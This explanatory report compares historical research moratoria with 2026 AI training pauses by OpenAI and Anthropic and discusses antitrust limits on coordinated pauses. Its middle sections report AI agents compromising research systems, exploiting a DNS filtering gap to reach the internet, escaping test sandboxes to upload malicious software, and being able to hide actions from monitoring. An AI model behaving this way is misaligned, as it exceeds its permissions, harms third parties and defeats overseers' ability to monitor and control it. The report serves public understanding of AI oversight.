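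The work did not restart everywhere at once. The researchers said that nobody should resume in a country that had not decided on its rules, which for the moment excluded the United States, the largest funder of flu research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. WGBH's *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research* reported in 2013 that Kawaoka therefore had to wait, while Fouchier expected to start again within weeks using money from other sources. The pause gave governments time to review their rules, but the people who wanted to do the experiments decided when to stop and when to resume.

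The American government imposed the next pause itself. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. The White House also asked scientists who already had grants for this work to stop voluntarily. Privately funded work could continue, and so could research on other microbes. The pause first affected about 20 projects, but NIH later let roughly half resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such projects individually before funding them.

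A funder can enforce a pause through grant applications and progress reports, but it has to predict what an experiment will do. In 2016 NIH decided that a project on bat coronaviruses run by EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit with partners in Wuhan, fell outside the pause, but required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than the original. Although NIH could withdraw the money, it still ended up in a dispute over whether they had met this condition. In 2021 it said that they had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth Alliance denied.

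In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension. Federal agencies had to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight, and suspend such research in the United States until the White House science office had written a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. NIH told its grant holders to identify any work that might qualify, and by July it had moved to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The science office had 120 days to write the policy but missed the September 2025 deadline, which left the suspension with no clear end.

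### Heritable genome editing

In March 2015, Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, joined 16 colleagues in another call for restraint. They strongly discouraged anyone from attempting a pregnancy using heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child can pass the change on. A cheap new editing method called CRISPR had made this feasible. Within weeks, a Chinese team reported that it had edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

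That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington took a similar position. They said scientists could edit embryos in the laboratory, but it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed that it was acceptable. No one had to sign anything, and no organisation was responsible for checking clinics or deciding when society agreed.

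In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had kept the work largely secret, although several scientists abroad knew of his plans and did not warn anyone publicly. He claimed his work was consistent with international guidance, which had set out conditions for such trials without clearly prohibiting them. A third child from the experiment was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

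In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, again including Berg, proposed a more definite moratorium. Governments would promise not to allow any pregnancies with gene-edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, but only after giving public notice and consulting other countries. Laboratory research would continue. Governments never adopted the plan together, although many already had laws against the practice. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited it, a few with possible exceptions.

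By 2025 no further births had come to light. It is hard to know how much the calls for a moratorium contributed, because He's prison sentence, national laws and the medical risks also discouraged attempts. In May 2025 three organisations that represent scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year American start-ups said they were raising money for research on editing embryos. A commercial market that barely existed in 2015 may now be forming, and it will be a different kind of test of the restraint than one ambitious scientist was.

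### The nuclear test moratorium

Public fear of radioactive fallout grew after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop if the United States and Britain did. They refused because they had tests planned for that summer, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn.

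Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in July and August 1958 and concluded that a worldwide network of monitoring stations could detect all but the smallest explosions. President Eisenhower and the British government then each offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty negotiations would begin. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped. Each government set its own terms but made its restraint conditional on that of the others.

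All three continued to design and build nuclear weapons and missiles. The American laboratory at Los Alamos also secretly carried out dozens of experiments with nuclear yields so small that officials did not count them as tests. Fallout revealed large explosions in the atmosphere, but small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. The treaty talks stalled because the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors and the Soviet government feared that they would spy.

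France had never joined the pause. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet Union complained that France was helping its Western allies, but did not resume testing until a year and a half after the first French explosion. By then the American promise had formally lapsed, because Eisenhower had announced in December 1959 that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first.

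On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, ending a moratorium that had lasted two years and ten months. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. A series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have started while the moratorium still held. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests the following April.

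In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could monitor these from outside the other's territory, so they no longer had to agree on inspections. The treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow weapons development.

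### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that regulates whaling, voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It planned to review the decision by 1990, but has never reached the three-quarters majority needed to lift it. Indigenous communities can still hunt for their own needs, and governments may license catches for research. Japan killed thousands of whales under research licences and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic programme. Norway had objected to the moratorium, so it was not legally bound and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed in 2006. Japan left in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters. Even so, commercial catches are far smaller than before the moratorium.

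### The cases compared

| Pause | Who stopped | What stayed allowed | How others could check | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists worldwide | All but two types of experiment | Publications and gossip | 7 months | A conference agreed on graded rules |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 39 researchers and their US funders | Other flu research | Funders and a small field | 1 year | The researchers, once some countries had rules |
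| US virus funding, 2014 | Federal funders and grant holders | Private work, other microbes, exempted projects | Grant reports | 3 years 2 months | Review of each project |
| US virus funding, 2025 | Federal funders and grant holders | Work outside the order's definition | Grant reports | Past its planned 120 days | No replacement policy by the deadline |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | Most scientists and clinics | Laboratory work on embryos | Hardly at all before a birth | 3½ years to the first known breach | Restraint continued after the breach |
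| Nuclear tests, 1958 | US, Britain, Soviet Union | Weapons design and production | Fallout and seismographs | 2 years 10 months | Soviet tests, then a partial treaty |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | Most whaling countries | Subsistence and research catches | Ships, markets and observers | Still in force | Three countries resumed |

### Do the usual lessons hold?

Few actors, visible violations, little money at stake and a planned exit each probably help a pause succeed. People often conclude from these cases that pauses work best under these conditions, but none of the four separates the successes from the failures very well.

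The nuclear moratorium collapsed even though it had only three members, while hundreds of biologists kept to the recombinant DNA pause. The number of actors seems to matter less than whether they depend on someone who supports the pause. Most molecular biologists needed grants from a few agencies and wanted to publish in journals that their colleagues edited. The Soviet Union didn't need anyone's permission to test. He Jiankui worked in a field with many clinics and used both public and private money, so no single funder could have stopped him.

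The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing even though everyone could detect the explosions, and it announced the resumption in advance. Visibility seems to have mattered more for what governments were willing to promise than for whether they complied. In 1963 they banned the tests they could detect from abroad and allowed the ones they couldn't. Biologists in 1974 trusted each other without any way of checking, but they were deferring a few experiments for a few months, and a cheat would have gained little.

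Money explains some of the pattern. Biologists kept the 1974 pause before there was a biotechnology industry, and some broke the NIH rules once they were racing to clone insulin. But money did not motivate the Soviet tests, and fame seems to have motivated He Jiankui at least as much as profit. Whaling is a small industry in Norway and Japan, yet both governments defended it for decades, partly out of national pride. A better explanation is that pauses hold when the participants have little at stake of any kind, including security and prestige. This fits these cases fairly well, but it is close to circular, since people with little at stake have little reason to object to a pause.

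Plans for ending a pause have a mixed record. The Asilomar conference took place on schedule and produced rules that let most work resume. The bird flu pause overran its planned 60 days by ten months, the 1990 review of whaling settled nothing, and the American science office missed its 2025 deadline. The pauses that ended successfully, on time or late, ended with rules for doing the activity more safely. In 2015 the summit organisers made edited pregnancies conditional on broad agreement in society, which nobody could measure. He Jiankui could then claim to be following guidance that most of his colleagues thought he had broken.

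These conclusions rest on a small and unusual sample. Historians write about pauses that happened and ended dramatically. Proposals that nobody followed leave fewer records, as do quiet decisions not to start something, so anyone who counts only the famous moratoria will overestimate how often a call for one succeeds. Time describes the 1974 letter as the first attempt at such self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results anyway.

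The cases also influenced one another. The bird flu researchers partly modelled their pause on the one for recombinant DNA, and Berg signed the calls for restraint in 1974, 2015 and 2019. Three of the four main cases come from biology, where scientists already had shared funders, journals and safety rules. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, argue from the early NIH guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves, although they acknowledge that accidents and new government controls in the years before they wrote seemed to suggest otherwise. Seven pauses, several of them related, can show that pausing is possible, but not which of four conditions made it work.

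### How far does AI training resemble these cases?

Like the biologists of 1974, AI developers today know more than anyone else about a danger that is mostly conjectural, and some of them want to slow down. But the biologists stopped before there was an industry to lose money. AI companies already earn billions from their models and compete to release the next one, so they are closer to the laboratories that raced to clone insulin, where some people cut corners even though leading biologists had shaped the safety rules.

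Asilomar's graded containment is a better model for AI than its seven-month pause. Amodei's proposal to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards also makes precautions increase with the risk. Biologists could usually assign an experiment to a containment level by looking at its ingredients, such as DNA from a tumour virus, but AI developers can't tell what a model will be able to do from its training data or planned compute. NIH had the same problem with altered viruses, when it had to decide before an experiment whether the result would be more dangerous.

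NIH could withhold its grants, but no single public funder pays for frontier AI training, so governments would need another way to stop it, such as a law or control over the chips. A pause by AI companies would look more like the bird flu pause of 2012. In that case, the researchers under criticism set their own limits, partly to forestall government action, and later declared the pause over. Companies that pause voluntarily may still do useful safety work, but outsiders have good reason to want a say in when they restart.

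He Jiankui edited human embryos with a small team and the help of a fertility clinic. Nobody can yet train a frontier model that cheaply or discreetly, so AI training is easier to restrain than embryo editing. That difference will shrink as algorithms improve. A moratorium that works on five companies could fail a few years later if 500 small groups can train comparable models.

The nuclear moratorium is the closest precedent for a pause on AI training between the United States and China. It involved a few powerful rivals with large facilities, each afraid that the others would get ahead. A data centre is as hard to hide as a test site, but outsiders can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In this respect AI training is more like an underground nuclear test than an atmospheric one. Governments left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty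 because they could not agree on inspections.

The Soviet tests of 1961 also show how quickly a prepared country can make up for lost time. The 1958 moratorium left laboratories free to design weapons they could not test, and a pause on large training runs would leave AI researchers similarly free to prepare. The compute overhang would then let developers restart with a much larger run.

Exemptions could cause trouble too. Many supporters of an AI pause would let developers continue safety research, which sometimes requires training new models. Somebody would have to decide which training runs were really for safety and whether developers could sell the resulting models. Whaling governments let each country issue its own research licences, and for three decades Japanese shops sold meat from whales caught under them.

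## Have AI companies paused training, and have they done it together?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training twice in 2026. Neither made its pauses depend on what a rival did, and both kept other work going throughout. The two companies and several rivals made some promises in common, such as hiring outside auditors, but none requires anyone to stop training.

### OpenAI's pauses

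OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an early restriction on the use of a model rather than its training. OpenAI had given some staff a model trained for long tasks, and paused access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. It used the failures to design better tests. It published this account on 20 July. The same day, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down a service its training runs relied on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some of the runs later restarted under tighter controls.

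On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, though that pause had apparently ended by then, and it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new security requirements were in place, but kept holding back some smaller experiments.

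OpenAI used the time mainly to isolate its training systems better and to monitor more of what its agents do. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first so that research could restart before other work.

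The isolation failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring, however, raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报.

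OpenAI stopped that run for good. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*). Inference means using an existing model. The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service OpenAI sells to software developers. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

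In those tests, teams of agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems. Some succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming on 1 October. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI puts the pause at 11 days, which counts from the incident on 20 September. It decided to stop its other work only after stopping the first run, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

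It is also unclear how much training stopped. A model doesn't need tools during pretraining, so a pause on training "with tool-use" might not have covered it. In its restart announcement, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI mentioned reinforcement learning and internal use of its models, but not pretraining. Yet in its 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that it had paused "training and evaluation of our most capable models", without the tool-use qualification. If pretraining continued, OpenAI gave up less by pausing than that sentence implies.

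### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had similar trouble during the summer. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had escaped a test environment and reached the internet, 北京商报 reports. In one, a model uploaded malicious software to a public library that Python programmers use. Two of the affected companies learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them. The models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

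In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and moved pretraining researchers to safeguards. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work, so this part of the slowdown had a clearer condition for ending than most pauses do. It is less clear when all the paused training resumed.

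Anthropic's second pause, the pretraining delay announced on 30 November, was still in force in early December. The Associated Press reports that a few weeks before the announcement, METR had published an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, based on internal data and interviews with staff. METR found that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. The delay is small compared with that speedup. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks did at the earlier rate.

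| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Stated reason | Who could check | Rivals bound to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Other training | Several weeks | Models got out of test environments | Anthropic | None |
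| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | ChatGPT, sales to developers and possibly pretraining | Up to 11 days, ending 1 October | An agent reached the internet | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic, November | The next large pretraining run | Existing products and smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | More time for security and alignment | Anthropic and, to some extent, its embedded evaluators | None |

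The fourth column of a table like this usually relies on what the company itself reports. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a trial review, and reported in October that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. Their findings were about the security of the systems, and there is no sign that anyone outside OpenAI checked whether its training had stopped.

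### Did any company stop because another did?

All four pauses were unilateral. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to stop and when to restart, and neither offered to stop for longer if the other joined in. They also gave each other little opportunity to join. OpenAI seems to have announced its two-week pause after it was over, and its September pause ended six days after the company made it public. Anthropic, however, announced its November delay while others still had time to copy it.

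The summer pauses came close together because the companies had discovered similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, told Axios that researchers at the AI companies were worried because the problem was more widespread and longer-lasting than they had first thought.

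Fortune reports that some people in the industry thought the summer pauses resulted directly from a public statement by AI companies' employees. Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator on AI, asked whether the pauses were a success for the statement, but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". The companies instead cited the incidents, which also prompted the statement, so it is hard to say how much difference the statement made.

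In the games described earlier, a developer gains by pausing alone only if the pause removes enough of its own expected loss. Three of the four pauses fit this reasonably well. OpenAI's agents had taken over part of its own research systems and later escaped onto the internet, and Anthropic's had broken into other companies' computers, which exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and bad publicity. A company has selfish reasons to fix such problems before it continues. Anthropic's November delay fits less well, because the company says no particular incident or concern led to it.

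Amodei hopes that good examples will spread. In his November essay, he describes asking people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies, he writes, almost always become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that require little sacrifice. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, but it did not commit to a matching delay in its essay of 30 November, published hours after Anthropic announced its delay.

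### Employees ask for a way to slow down

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared in July. By December, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and political tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

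The signatories did not ask anyone to stop training or promise to do so themselves. This probably explains why so many senior people signed, and why OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies within hours. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a comment beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The pauses that followed suggest that his claim was too strong, at least for stops of a few weeks. Companies may still be unwilling to stop alone for long enough to make a large difference.

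John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. In August Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters it was important to start building tools for coordination "across labs and across countries". The companies have since taken some steps toward coordinating, mainly by letting outsiders see more of what they do.

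### Embedded evaluators

In the first of his two essays on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

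The other companies' leaders responded warmly to the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already supported being able to slow down, according to a Google researcher who signed the July statement. But neither Altman nor Musk promised to delay a training run in response.

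The evaluators check that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei considers this the most important step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. Evaluators have no power to stop a run, but if they can see which runs are using a company's chips, they can tell its rivals whether it has paused. That would give the rivals some of the confidence that an assurance game requires.

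Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, so it has kept at least part of this promise. But thezvi, who called the commitment excellent, writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee. He attributes this partly to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. This concern is reasonable because evaluators who visit several competitors could carry secrets between them. But restricted access also limits how far a rival could rely on the evaluators' reports, since they may not be able to rule out a training run in a part of the company they can't see.

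### The White House Accord

By 14 September, according to Axios, President Trump had rejected the idea of guardrails for AI, saying that the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Associated Press reported that he promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, so he doesn't seem to have changed his mind about slowing it down.

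CNA (2026) reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force met on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the Accord. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce by then how its internal controls will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review their compliance.

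All of these deadlines were still ahead when the companies met, so the Accord had produced mostly promises, and none of the milestones includes a penalty for missing it. If the companies keep their promises, auditors may catch problems like the ones that led to the summer's pauses. But a company could meet every milestone without delaying any training, so the Accord is a common safety standard rather than a collective pause.

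It does include two groups that previous efforts had mostly left out. Meta and SpaceX are frontier developers that have shown less public interest in pausing than Anthropic or OpenAI. Nvidia makes most of the chips the others train on, so its cooperation would matter if governments decided to limit large training runs by controlling the supply of chips.

No Chinese company signed, and China has not publicly offered to pause. After a visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, in late September, the White House announced further talks with China and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The American government called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement referred to an AI dialogue. Amodei welcomed these steps in his November essay. A hotline could help the two countries avoid mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't commit either government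 to slowing down.

### Agreement between companies, or a law?

On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published different proposals for slowing down in a more organised way. OpenAI wants developers to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the models were doing. "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," Altman wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit (2026).

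Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity over time, even though the figures are valuable to competitors. But it calculates them with internal software, so outsiders can't check them.

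Amodei wants a law instead. His five principles would make risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators compulsory, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. He argues against relying only on large technology companies to regulate themselves. A law would bind companies that don't want to slow down, whereas OpenAI's plan would work only if they joined voluntarily. For now, no company has to follow either proposal. Anthropic describes its recent actions as first steps towards following its framework, which it can still change at any time.

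### Do the companies mean it?

In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI worldwide. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down and that he thought Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Anthropic has since delayed a large training run, which is some evidence against his view, but the company was still speeding up by METR's measure at the time.

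The timing of the delay also invites suspicion. Anthropic announced it eleven days after its shares began trading on 19 November, following the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion. The shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. A company that seems careful may appeal to investors who worry about accidents or regulation, and its warnings also imply that its products are extraordinarily powerful. But one day's share price can't show why Anthropic delayed the run, or even that the delay caused the rise. It does suggest that investors didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much. If they are right, the delay is weaker evidence of how much Anthropic would give up for safety, though it may be just as useful for safety work.

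Amodei has never said he wants a full pause. He gives three reasons why he thinks one is infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states could build powerful AI first, the world would lose large benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason applies only to a pause that leaves out China or other authoritarian states. The other two would apply even to a joint pause by every developer in the world, at least if it were long.

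thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters, and suspects that he wouldn't. The answer would affect how rivals should interpret Anthropic's restraint. If Amodei would join a full pause that China kept, then Anthropic is holding out for a better agreement. If he wouldn't, its delays are the most that anyone should expect from it, however many others join.

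Even the limited coordination that Amodei wants may need government help. He wrote in September that some of the most effective ways for companies to slow down together are "legally challenging".

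## Can competing companies lawfully agree to pause?

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) is the main legal obstacle to a joint slowdown. A company may stop training on its own, and rivals can usually warn one another about dangerous models. But American rivals that agreed to stop training together would run a serious legal risk unless a statute protected them.

### Why the law distrusts agreements to hold back

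Suppose rival firms together sell 100 machines a year at $10 each, and each machine costs $6 to make, so their combined profit is $400. If they agree to make only 80 and the price rises to $13, their profit rises to $560, while buyers get fewer machines and pay more for each. One firm couldn't raise the price this way alone, because its rivals would serve the customers it turned away.

An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly can hurt buyers even if prices stay the same. Each company saves money on research and keeps its customers, since nobody offers them anything better. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning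 diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel.

The carmakers' agreements made other people's air dirtier, whereas an AI pause is supposed to protect outsiders. But American antitrust law mainly protects competition and the buyers who benefit from it. In Pigou's terms, a court would count the loss to B, the customer who buys an older model from A, and give little weight to the gain to C, the outsider who faces a lower risk of disaster.

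Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against any benefits to it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Customers can recover three times their losses from an illegal agreement, and executives can go to prison for the most serious violations.

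### Matching decisions and agreements

Companies that reach the same decision separately don't break Section 1 of the Sherman Act. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a case against regional phone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for staying out. By this test the AI pauses of 2026 look lawful, since OpenAI and Anthropic each gave their own reasons and asked for nothing in return.

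But companies can form an agreement without a contract or a meeting. In a 1939 case, a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, asking them to insist on minimum ticket prices. Each distributor could see who else had received it, and most of them went along. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to infer an agreement, even without evidence that the distributors had talked to one another.

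A collective pause is legally awkward because developers in an assurance game need confidence that the others will stop too. If a company announces "we will stop if you do", a court could treat the offer as one side of an agreement. A pause that doesn't depend on what rivals do is the safest legally, but it is also the most likely to make a company lose its lead.

### A pause triggered by a failed test

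In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that developers stop together only after one of their models turns out to be dangerous. Developers or outside experts test every frontier model for abilities such as manipulating people, finding security flaws or developing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer at first pauses alone. It stops training that model and similar ones, doesn't release them, restricts access to similar models already on the market, and stops publishing related research.

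The other developers then learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. Meanwhile, the first developer isolates the failed model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use, preferably under outside supervision. Work resumes once the model passes a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause. Unlike the immediate pause that the 2023 open letter called for, this pause begins only after a test reveals a danger.

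Alaga and Schuett leave open where the thresholds should be and which models count as similar. If "similar" means about the same size, one failure could stop every frontier developer. If it means the same design and training data, each developer could claim that its rivals' failures were irrelevant to its own models.

Companies could also abuse the scheme. The leading developer could exaggerate a danger to hold back rivals, and a developer that had fallen behind could trigger a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent tests and ways for employees to report manipulation. They also expect developers to invest more in safety and share what they learn, because one company's failure would stop the others too.

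### Four ways to make developers comply

The same steps could be enforced by public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor or a law. The choice affects how well the pause would hold and how likely it is to break antitrust law.

| Legal form | Who checks and enforces | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and critics | Low if each company decides alone |
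| Mutual agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | High |
| Shared auditor | The auditor, under its contracts with developers | Low for sharing test results, higher for coordinating a stop |
| Legal duty | A regulator, through fines | Low for whatever the law requires |

In the version that relies on public pressure, developers publish their test results and outsiders urge them to stop if the results are bad. Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by making their commitments separately, without discussing them with one another. But nobody can force a developer to stop, and a developer may accept some bad publicity for a very profitable model. Alaga and Schuett like this version least and see it as a temporary solution.

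A mutual agreement would let developers enforce the pause through a contract. But a developer that expected to gain $5 billion by finishing first would willingly pay a $1 billion penalty, so the penalty would have to grow with the company's revenue. A mutual agreement is also the form of pause most exposed to antitrust challenge, because the contract would be written proof that rivals had promised not to train. If a court found the contract illegal, it would refuse to enforce the penalty.

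With a shared auditor, every developer hires the same organisation to test its models. The auditor tells the other developers when a model fails, and decides when they can all restart. Alaga and Schuett consider this the most promising version in the near term, since the tests would be consistent and the auditor could partly check compliance. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, since renamed METR, could fill this role.

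Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, seem too optimistic in expecting separate contracts with a third party to avoid the antitrust problem. Courts can find that rivals have agreed with one another even if each deals only with the same intermediary, provided each joins because it knows the others are joining. In 2015 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised five book publishers in this way to raise the price of e-books. An auditor that only reported test results and left each developer to decide what to do would be safer legally, but the developers would lose the assurance that their rivals had stopped.

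If a law orders developers to pause, they don't need an agreement with each other. A regulator can inspect them and fine those that continue, and elected governments rather than companies decide what risk is acceptable. Alaga and Schuett want such a law eventually, though they warn that it would take time to pass and that developers could lobby to weaken it.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a federal court in California, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages, a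 court order and a jury trial.

The plaintiffs' evidence consists entirely of public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' friendly replies as acceptance. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026) reports that they also cite the statement AI companies' employees signed in July as evidence that talks had begun months earlier.

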